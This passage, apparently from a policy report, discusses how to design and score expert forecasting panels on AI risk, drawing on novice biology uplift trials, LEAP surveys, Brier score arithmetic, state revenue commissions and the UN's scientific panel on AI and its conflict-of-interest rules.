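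Only nine people finished the three tasks, so the trial's estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a serious hindrance to more than double the success rate. The interval excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect. It is therefore fair to say that the trial found no large effect, but not that it showed models do not help novices.

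Loose wording can easily make a question hard to score. Suppose the panel had forecast whether models would "significantly improve" novices' success at growing cells. Among all participants, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who stayed for the full study, 79.7 percent succeeded with models and 62.5 percent without, and the difference was significant. Yes and no are both defensible answers, so the organizer has to choose the analysis in advance. The answer also depends partly on the size of the trial, because larger trials can detect smaller effects.

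The choice of task matters even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one virology test, novices with models scored 0.277 on average, compared with 0.051 for novices without them. A panel member who thought models made novices far more capable would have been right about the computer problems but wrong about laboratory work.

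A question about how many times better novices perform with a model needs to define "times better". The same study reports an overall improvement of 4.16 times, but gives a confidence interval for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 5 to 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. People could have disagreed at length over how to score a question asking whether models would make novices "at least four times as accurate".

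Trials also go out of date. This one tested models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with Mythos 5.2. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating each new version's uplift from its test scores, and running another trial when the estimate passes a preset limit. A panel could forecast the uplift instead, and the next trial would show how accurate the forecast was.

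### Splitting up the larger question

Nobody convenes a panel because they care how novices do in a trial. They care whether someone will use the model to kill people. The trial is one part of that question, and an organizer can ask for the parts separately:

1. Will the model raise novices' success in the trial by at least 10 percentage points?
2. If it does, would it help them about as much with a real pathogen?
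3. If it would, will somebody get past the safeguards and make a serious attempt within a year?
4. If somebody does, will the attempt cause mass casualties?

Suppose a member answers 20, 50, 2 and 5 percent. Multiplying these gives 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. If the trial shows the increase, the first answer becomes 100 percent and the product rises to 1 in 2,000. Another member may reach the same product from very different answers, and comparing their answers to each question shows where they disagree.

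Only the trial question is sure to be answered on schedule. Researchers can partly test whether results carry over to a real pathogen by checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on others. They can test the safeguards by paying people to attack them. Estimates of how many people want to commit mass murder and would turn to this model for help are mostly guesswork.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better forecasts from people, used a version of this approach in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that models had reached particular test results. The median expert put the annual risk at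 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models matched expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. The experts did not expect such capabilities before 2030, but later testing found that models already had some of them. That testing showed the forecast of model capabilities to be badly wrong, whereas the epidemic forecast may never get such a check.

Splitting a question can also create false confidence. The approach comes from nuclear engineering, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic accident into smaller failures and estimated the chance of each. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this works when engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, and that AI systems used in open-ended settings do not meet this condition. The four questions above cover only novices. A trained biologist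 may benefit from a model sooner than a beginner, and multiplying the answers to those questions would miss that. An organizer should also ask for a direct estimate of the total. If it is much higher than the product of the parts, members probably have another route in mind and should describe it.

### How a standing panel writes its questions

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has put forecasting questions to experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. In LEAP's first three surveys, 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy gave complete forecasts. About 1,400 members of the public also took part, as did 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly in geopolitical tournaments.

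Each survey has five or six questions. The staff take ideas from their advisers, the panelists, research papers, policy reports, prediction websites and public statements by AI leaders, and then write resolution criteria for each question. Sometimes they begin with an open question, as in the first survey, which asked what AI's main cognitive limitations would be in 2030. They turned the common answers into a list and, in the next survey, asked what share of the expert panel would still consider each limitation serious in 2030. An AI risk panel could do the same with its members' worries, so that the organizer's own idea of danger does not limit the questions.

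For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. LEAP scores these so that a panelist's best strategy is to report what they believe. For the 75 percent number, for instance, the penalty is three times as large when the result is above the forecast as when it is equally far below. But if only the top few forecasters win prizes, a panelist may do better by making extreme forecasts and hoping to be lucky.

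LEAP settles its questions with published data or commissioned research when it can. Otherwise, it plans to ask panelists on the closing date for their best estimates of the true value and use those estimates as the answer. It is also exploring scores that compare panelists' forecasts with one another's. These substitutes are reasonable for a quantity that experts can observe but nobody has measured. They are much riskier for dangerous capabilities, because panelists who all make the same mistake will score well if they are judged against their own opinions.

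Even careful question writers make mistakes. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Another question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow," "moderate" or "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent. The original paper called this a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, wording the institute later corrected. The figure is an expected share of votes, and a panelist can expect 23 percent of colleagues to choose "rapid" while being nearly certain that it will not win the vote.

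### What the panel forecast about risk

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered major risks. The table gives median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Event | Assumed AI progress to 2030 | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | No assumption | 62% by 2050 |
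| The US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds | No assumption | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | Slow | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | Rapid | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| A catastrophe of that size from any cause | Rapid | 15% by 2100 |
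| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | Slow | $46 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | Rapid | $70 billion |

Superforecasters put the probability of the harm event at 70 percent, and the public put it at 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 50 percent chance it would happen by 2035. The event is a good choice for a panel because it is serious enough to matter and, by these forecasts, likely enough that members may live to see who was right. People could still argue over whether AI "drove" it.

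The question about government restrictions had an early test. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count because the question covered only restrictions on a model's initial release, and Anthropic had already released both. A forecaster who expected governments to intervene that summer was broadly right but got no credit. That is frustrating, but letting the organizer decide afterward what was close enough would be worse, because scores would then depend partly on the organizer's leniency.

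Another weakness of forecasts that assume slow or rapid progress is that each can be scored only if its assumption holds. If progress is rapid, nobody will learn how many people would have died or how much money criminals would have stolen had it been slow. If progress is moderate, neither forecast can be scored. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not help much with these conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

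### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast the answers to 172 questions, on topics from next-year technology to human extinction. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

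| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

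On average, experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same mistake in an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved but superforecasters had not. This supports scoring people often, since at least some of them learn from it.

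Forecasters can also overestimate technology, as they did with green energy in the same tournament. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts were almost exactly as accurate on their own subjects as the superforecasters were.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat two naive forecasts, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The naive forecasts had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not occur.

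### The Brier score and its limits

LEAP scores yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 percent scores about 0.84, both much worse than 0.25.

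A single surprise can ruin a forecaster's score, but a panel needs many questions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one, especially when the events are rare. In a long series of questions where the true chance is always 5 percent, one member might always say 5 percent and another always 1 percent. The second member understates the risk by a factor of five.

| | Member who says 5% | Member who says 1% | Difference |
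|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | 0.9025 | 0.9801 | 0.0776 |
| Score if it does not | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | −0.0024 |
| Average, at a true chance of 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0491 | 0.0016 |

The member who is right has the better average, but only by 0.0016. On 95 percent of the questions, nothing happens and the member who is wrong scores slightly better. The difference therefore jumps between −0.0024 and 0.0776, and its standard deviation is

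(0.0776 + 0.0024) × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0174.

Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0174 divided by √*n*. For the true gap of 0.0016 to equal two standard errors,

√*n* = 2 × 0.0174 ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 21.8, so *n* ≈ 475.

With only 50 questions, the member who says 1 percent would have the better score about 28 percent of the time. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it would need about seven years to reach 475, even if all of them were of this kind.

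The questions must also be independent. Ten questions about whether one new model will pass ten similar tests may all turn out the same way, in which case they are worth little more than a single question. Adding panel members does not help, because they are all forecasting the same events. Switching to the logarithmic score, which punishes a forecaster more heavily for giving a very low probability to something that happens, would help a little, reducing the number to about 304.

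Telling two forecasters apart takes far fewer questions when the events are not rare. If the true chance is 50 percent, it takes 25 questions to distinguish a member who says 50 percent from one who says 10 percent. If the true chance is 1 percent, it takes 2,475 questions to distinguish a member who says 1 percent from one who says 0.2 percent, although the two forecasts again differ by a factor of five. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 in LEAP's ninth survey, 0.08 percent and 1 percent, are similarly low, and no panel will ever see enough catastrophes to score them.

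### Practice cases and early indicators

One remedy is to give members practice cases, which are past questions whose answers the organizer knows. The organizer shows them the evidence available at the time, collects their forecasts and reveals what happened. A panel can complete dozens of cases in a few months, and the organizer can favor those where the outcome was uncertain, since they are the best way to learn about each member.

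The two novice studies would make a good pair because a member who takes impressive test scores at face value will probably do well on the question about the computer problems and badly on the one about the laboratory trial, while a member who dismisses test scores will probably do the opposite. Using only cases in which models turned out to be harmless would teach the panel to answer "no" every time.

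Panel members may already know published results, so organizers can use unpublished results or collect forecasts while a trial is still running. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial before the respondents knew its results. The researchers also asked how the results changed respondents' views of biological risk.

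That follow-up matters because a near-term indicator is useful only if it would change somebody's estimate of the risk. Suppose a member puts the risk of a serious attack at 4 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a trial will show a large benefit from the model. If that result would raise the member's estimate to 12 percent, and the opposite result would lower it to 2 percent, the trial is worth watching. If the estimate would stay at 4 percent either way, the trial has no bearing on this member's view of the risk. An organizer can ask for these numbers beforehand and drop the indicators that would not change any member's estimate.

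*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. This range is sensible for an AI panel because the questions require judgment but resolve while members are still serving, so they can learn from the results.

The serious objection is that someone who is good at forecasting trials and test scores may be no good at forecasting catastrophes. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that tidy tournament questions do not represent the messiness of real situations. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms that gives some support to both sides. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

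The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones. Short-term skill may still help with long-term questions, because nobody yet knows whose long-term estimates are right, and 38 questions measure skill too roughly to reveal a weak correlation. But a panel cannot settle an argument about catastrophe by siding with whoever has the best record on settled questions.

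Practice cases are still useful because they can expose members who misread trial evidence or are always far too confident, and whose judgment about a catastrophe probably deserves less trust. A good record is less informative than a bad one. It shows that a member can judge how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell a 1 percent chance of an attack from a 5 percent chance. A panel that publishes both kinds of estimate should state that nobody has been able to check its estimates of the chance of an attack.

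## Choosing the members

Before practice cases can reveal which experts misread evidence, an organizer has to decide how many experts to appoint, which fields they should come from and who chooses them. States have made these choices in many different ways. Their experience favors small panels, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. The arithmetic of averaging supports a similar size for a different reason.

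### Size and diversity on state panels

In *Organizational Structure and the Optimal Design of Policymaking Panels*, Krause and Douglas (2013) tested the common assumption that larger, more varied panels are more accurate. They used the forecasts of 25 state consensus commissions for fiscal years 1987 to 2008. Most commissions had between three and nine members.

Krause and Douglas measured the variety of interests on a commission, not the variety of expertise. According to Boyd and Dadayan, the measure depended on which of these a commission included:

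- partisan and nonpartisan appointees
- representatives of the legislature, the governor and independently elected agency heads
- Democrats, Republicans and members of third parties

This measure is based on members' affiliations, so three budget officers who all work for the governor would count as uniform even if they disagreed completely about economics. It would also count two legislators from opposite parties as diverse when both took their numbers from the same consultant.

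The study found a trade-off between size and diversity. On commissions with three or four members, more diversity made forecasts slightly more accurate. On larger commissions, it made forecasts less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grew with size. Adding diversity to a large commission increased forecast error slightly more than three times as much as removing it from a small one. An organizer who is likely to get the balance wrong should therefore prefer a panel that is too small and uniform to one that is too large and varied.

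In a summary for AJPS, the journal that published the study, Krause sorted states by how well their commissions balanced size against diversity. Indiana, Maine, Alaska, Nevada, Kentucky and Hawaii had the best structures. Eight states, including Massachusetts, Michigan and Florida, had commissions that were too small and uniform. The commissions in Wyoming, Nebraska, Washington, Kansas and New York were too large and varied.

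These judgments are about structure, and a well-structured commission can still forecast badly. Boyd and Dadayan say Alaska and Nevada are among the states that tend to have larger forecast errors, because both depend heavily on a few industries. Ranking the states by accuracy therefore isn't enough to check Krause's list.

### Whether size and diversity caused the errors

The study covers 25 commissions over 22 years, or at most 550 annual forecasts. Because membership rules tend to stay the same from year to year, it is closer to a comparison of 25 sets of rules. States also chose those rules for their own reasons. A legislature that distrusts the governor may demand a seat for every faction, and the same distrust may delay or distort the forecast in ways that shrinking the commission would not fix.

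Krause put Indiana's structure among the best and Washington's among the worst, although the two are similar. CSG Midwest describes Indiana's committee as having two members appointed by the governor and four by the legislature's party caucuses. When Boyd and Dadayan surveyed the states in 2013, Washington's council also had two governor's appointees, along with four members from the legislature. Either state's rules may have been different during the years Krause studied, or it may matter that Washington seats legislators while Indiana's caucuses appoint other people. If the problem is having politicians as members, we can learn little from the finding about a panel of virologists.

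Krause and Douglas attribute the pattern to coordination losses. Members of a large, varied group have to explain themselves to people with different training and loyalties, and they fail to convey some of what they know. Once the group reaches a certain size, another point of view adds more confusion than information.

If discussion loses information, which is plausible, a large and varied panel should forecast worse than a calculation that involves no discussion. Nebraska's nine-member board offers a rough test. Its forecasts of total revenue were only trivially less accurate than the plain average of the agency forecasts it received, and coordination losses that small would hardly matter. But nine people with expertise of their own should have been able to improve on the agency forecasts, and their failure to do so may be a coordination loss of another kind.

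An AI panel could run a better test of group size than any state has. An organizer with 60 experts and a set of practice cases could randomly divide the experts into five groups of four and five groups of eight. Each expert would write down an estimate before the group met. If the larger groups' joint answers fell further behind the average of their members' estimates in accuracy than the smaller groups' answers did, discussion would be losing information in the larger groups.

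Krause and Douglas suggest two remedies. Members could serve longer terms, so that they learn to trust each other, and they could rely solely on common information from the panel's independent staff. Relying on the same information would make meetings easier, but every member would also inherit its mistakes. The effect of these shared mistakes can be calculated.

### What each extra member adds

Suppose every member's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one member's mistake says nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistake. With *n* members, the sum of their errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Averaging divides the total by *n*², so

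variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Adding members shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With ρ = 0.5, nine members reduce the variance to 0.556σ², which is what 1 ÷ 0.556, or 1.8, independent members would achieve. A hundred members are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no panel at this ρ can be equivalent to more than two.

| Panel size | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
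|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 40 | 40 | 4.55 | 1.95 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |

If each member's forecast of how many novices will finish a laboratory task typically misses by 4 percentage points, and the correlation between members' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average of nine forecasts typically misses by 2.98 points. Expanding the panel to 100 members reduces that to 2.84 points, while keeping nine members and lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces it to 2.15. The formula covers only errors that vary from one question to the next, so a safety margin that every member adds is a further source of error.

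Economists' forecasts behave much as the formula predicts. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. For each group size from 1 to 20, they drew 30,000 random groups and measured the average squared error of each group's mean forecast.

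| One-quarter-ahead forecast | Estimated correlation of errors | Squared error with 5 forecasters | Squared error with 15 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.58 | 66% of one forecaster's | 61% |
| Economic growth | 0.80 | 84% of one forecaster's | 82% |

Adding forecasters beyond the first five to ten brought little further gain. Real forecasters differ in skill and in how correlated they are with one another, but Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds exactly for the average group if σ² is the forecasters' average variance and ρ is their average covariance divided by that variance.

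The result describes groups drawn at random. In simulations from the same study, the best and worst groups of a given size can have very different errors. Choosing the right five people may therefore reduce error more than expanding the panel from five to fifteen.

It also assumes that each member brings an estimate of the same quantity, but sometimes a panel needs someone who knows a particular fact. Suppose that only one virologist in fifty knows that a certain laboratory step almost always fails for beginners. A random panel of five has about a 10 percent chance of including one who knows this, and a panel of forty has a 55 percent chance. Asking a few hundred specialists a written question and passing their answers to a small panel would be cheaper than enlarging the panel.

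Nobody has measured ρ for experts judging dangerous capabilities. It is probably high when they all read the same system card. Herding would raise it further, and using several similar language models as panelists might too. The organizer can lower it by giving members different evidence to examine before they meet, rather than having everyone rely on one staff briefing. One member could run new tests on the model, another could read transcripts of earlier tests, and a third could interview the novices from a laboratory trial. The staff can still give all the members the same definitions and description of the model, which makes discussion easier without telling anyone what to conclude.

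### Choosing between accuracy and variety

The most accurate experts often trained in the same places and make the same mistakes. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page work out when to prefer people who are individually less accurate. They divide forecasters into types. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors are more correlated with each other than with the errors of another type.

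In a made-up example, a panel will forecast the percentage of novices who finish a laboratory task, and the organizer can appoint virologists or general forecasters. The virologists' errors have a variance of 9, so they typically miss by 3 percentage points, and the covariance between two virologists' errors is 6.5. The general forecasters are individually less accurate, with an error variance of 20, but the covariance between two of their errors is only 3. The covariance between a virologist's error and a general forecaster's is 2.

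| Panel size | Best mix | Variance with the best mix | Variance with virologists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 virologists, 1 forecaster | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 3 virologists, 6 forecasters | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 | About 20 virologists, 80 forecasters | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Lamberson and Page show that, in general, the most accurate type of member should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors have the least in common should be the majority in a large one. Accuracy matters more on a panel of three because each member's individual errors still have a large effect, whereas on a panel of a hundred those errors mostly cancel and only the shared ones remain.

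An organizer who wants five to nine members is somewhere in between, and has no covariances to put into the calculation. The example is still a reason to distrust a panel of only virologists, however good they are. A panel on biological weapons could include members who would probably be wrong for different reasons, such as people who have done the laboratory work, people skilled at drawing out what a model can do, someone who has studied how past attackers behaved, and a forecaster with a good record.

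Giving one seat to industry and another to a campaign group makes a panel look balanced but does little for its accuracy if both members base their views on the same tests. Nebraska's agencies, for example, belonged to different branches of government but shared the same national forecasts. In Kansas, by contrast, staff from three state offices and three university economists each build an estimate with their own model before discussing a joint one. Krause and Douglas did not measure this kind of variety.

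The organizer can use track records to choose members where such records exist. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) proposes averaging the judgments of a small crowd instead of following one expert or averaging everybody, and notes that people are generally reluctant to rely on averages and prefer to find an expert. For a new AI panel, the organizer would have to get track records from practice cases.

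### Who appoints state panels and for how long

States that share forecasting do not always share the power to appoint members. The table's entries for Hawaii, Nevada and Washington show the rules as of 2013, when Boyd and Dadayan surveyed the states.

| State | Members | Who chooses them | Terms or qualifications | Krause's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 7 | Governor 3, Senate president 2, House speaker 2 | Four years for the governor's appointees, two for the others | Well structured |
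| Nevada | 5 | Governor | Private-sector experts in economics and taxation | Well structured |
| Washington | 6 | Governor 2, legislature 4 | No fixed term or required qualifications for the governor's appointees | Too large and varied |
| Nebraska | 9 | Legislature 5, governor 4 | Demonstrated expertise in tax policy, economics or forecasting | Too large and varied |

The entry on Washington's terms comes from the state's archived *Boards and Commissions* page. A member with no fixed term may serve for a long time or be removed as soon as the governor is displeased. Hawaii's fixed terms protect members more, and because the terms come in two lengths, the members need not all be replaced at once.

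Nevada's forecasting panel excludes government employees, but one politician chooses all its members. That may work because the forecast is checked in public within two years. A developer or minister who could appoint every member of an AI panel would have much more room to choose people with convenient views, since their judgments might never be tested against results.

The neatest selection rule is the one for Iowa's revenue estimating conference, which consists of a governor's designee, a member of the legislature's staff and a third person whom the first two agree on. For an AI panel, a regulator and a national science academy could each choose two members, and those four would agree on the rest. This rule tends to select people whom both sides find reasonable, but it also tends to exclude people with strong views, even when those views turn out to be right.

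Krause and Douglas's argument for longer terms applies to AI panels, where longer terms also allow time for scoring. At LEAP's pace, a member would answer roughly 200 questions in three years. But developers release new models every few months, and an expert who stops working with them will soon be out of date. A three-year term that requires hands-on work with each new model seems a reasonable compromise.

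### What a developer's employees know and stand to lose

The people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it. They know how it was trained, which tests went badly and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. Without their help, an outside biologist may spend a week discovering something that an engineer at the company could have quickly explained.

Engineers also have salaries, shares and colleagues that could influence their judgment. Governors without term limits underestimated revenue by far more than those in their final term, which shows that a personal stake can matter more than procedure. An engineer can bias a panel without lying, just by being slightly more skeptical of bad results than of good ones.

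Revenue panels include people with a stake in the forecast, alongside their rivals. *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas, 2006) similarly argues for a balance between political appointees and career civil servants within the governor's own agencies, with supervisors and subordinates chosen in different ways.

Whether experts with opposing goals make a better panel may depend on whether they tend to know the same things. *Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels* compares two experts who want opposite outcomes with two who want the same one. The opposed pair is better when the experts are likely either to both have the relevant information or to both lack it. If both have seen an alarming test result, two people who favor release might keep quiet, but a critic has a reason to bring it up. When one expert's knowledge says little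 about the other's, the like-minded pair is often better. For example, if two people who favor release have searched separately for reassuring evidence and neither offers any, their silence is informative.

Members of an AI panel who read the same test results are closer to the first case, which supports seating people with opposed interests. This works only if the critic has the same access as the developer's engineer. A critic who sees only a summary cannot reveal what the engineer leaves out.

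The developer's employees do not need a vote. They can explain the tests, answer questions and correct misunderstandings, then leave before the members give their estimates. The panel would get most of the employees' knowledge this way, and the employees' stake in the result would have less influence.

Employees of rival developers are a harder case because nobody can tell in advance which way they lean. They understand the technology and might welcome restrictions on a competitor, but they might also prefer a lenient standard because their own company's next model will face it too. This makes it difficult to balance them with someone who leans the other way.

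### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's scientific panel is the most prominent attempt to write composition rules for AI experts. They are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity.
- No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
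- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members.
- The list must reflect expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so.

According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the 40 appointed in February 2026 are 19 women and 21 men. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that their terms all end on February 11, 2029. Unless the UN reappoints some of them, the panel will lose all its experienced members at once.

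The UN panel's forty members are far more than the five to ten at which adding people stops improving the average much, and well outside the range that Krause and Douglas studied. But the panel reviews evidence on all of AI's effects for all the world's governments, and seven people could hardly claim to represent them. A panel of forty can also divide the work among smaller groups.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would be a poor choice for judging a biological capability threshold, because none of the short member biographies on its *Panel Members* page mentions virology or biosecurity. This is reasonable for a panel with such a broad remit, but a government that wants to know whether a model could replace a leading weapons specialist will need to consult other experts.

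Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts to the UN's AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence (Oweke, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a compromise between these positions. Governments and organizations nominate its authors, and a bureau of experts then selects them for expertise and for balance of geography, gender, institution and discipline (Bommasani 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

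The UN's open call also drew objections. The Trump administration complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at American ones. The panel's list includes staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. The rules allow this because the limit of two members per affiliation applies to each company separately, so 20 companies could in principle fill all 40 seats. Limiting the industry's influence would require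 a cap on the total number of members from the industry.

### Rules for conflicts of interest

Those ties became more important in September, when the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident. No member's biography lists a job at OpenAI, but Microsoft has invested heavily in the company, and Google DeepMind competes with it. The brief was fairly critical, which is some evidence against a bias in OpenAI's favor, but a competitor's interests could have biased it against the company.

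Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts." A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a job at the company, and it is not evidence that anyone changed a finding. Still, the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a panel's report no matter how competent the panel is.

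The General Assembly's resolution requires disclosure but does not specify who should read the disclosures or what should happen next. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report listed four funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount or conditions of each contribution.

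Tucker and colleagues describe how other bodies handle members' conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations of interests in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC members make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and to set up a standing committee with rules for recusing members from decisions that affect their interests. They disclose that one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

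An AI threshold panel most needs a recusal rule. If a member's shareholding is only disclosed, outsiders have reason to be suspicious, but the member's vote still counts in the average. The panel should also be large enough to work when a few members are recused. If three of five members have to step aside from a judgment on one developer, only two remain, which is a good reason to have seven or nine.

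Reputation can bias panel members, as money can. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI, or dismissing the warnings, has a reputation at stake. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. It makes more sense to appoint people with different published views and score all of them than to require recusal, which would remove nearly everyone who has thought about the subject.

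### When there are too few experts

Strict conflict-of-interest rules are easiest to apply when there are plenty of experts to replace those excluded. Industry pays for much of AI research, and Bommasani notes that even NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, depends on AI companies for much of its funding. Specialists who understand both pathogens and AI models are even rarer than AI researchers without industry funding. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold compares a model with one of a few world-leading specialists, which means few people can have the experience to judge whether a model meets it.

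Suppose 40 people in the world are qualified to judge a certain biological risk, and 30 of them have done paid work for an AI developer. A ban on all such ties leaves ten candidates for a panel of nine, and some of them will be too busy to serve. A ban that covers only the past two years and only the developer under review might leave 25. The second rule will usually be better, because the benefit of having a real choice of members outweighs the somewhat greater bias.

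A small pool is also easier to influence. A developer can hire, fund or befriend a dozen people at little cost, possibly without intending to influence anyone. *A Capture Theory of Committees* models an outside interest that tries to win over a committee's members. When the pool of experts is too small, the best protection in this model is to announce the committee's size but not who its members are.

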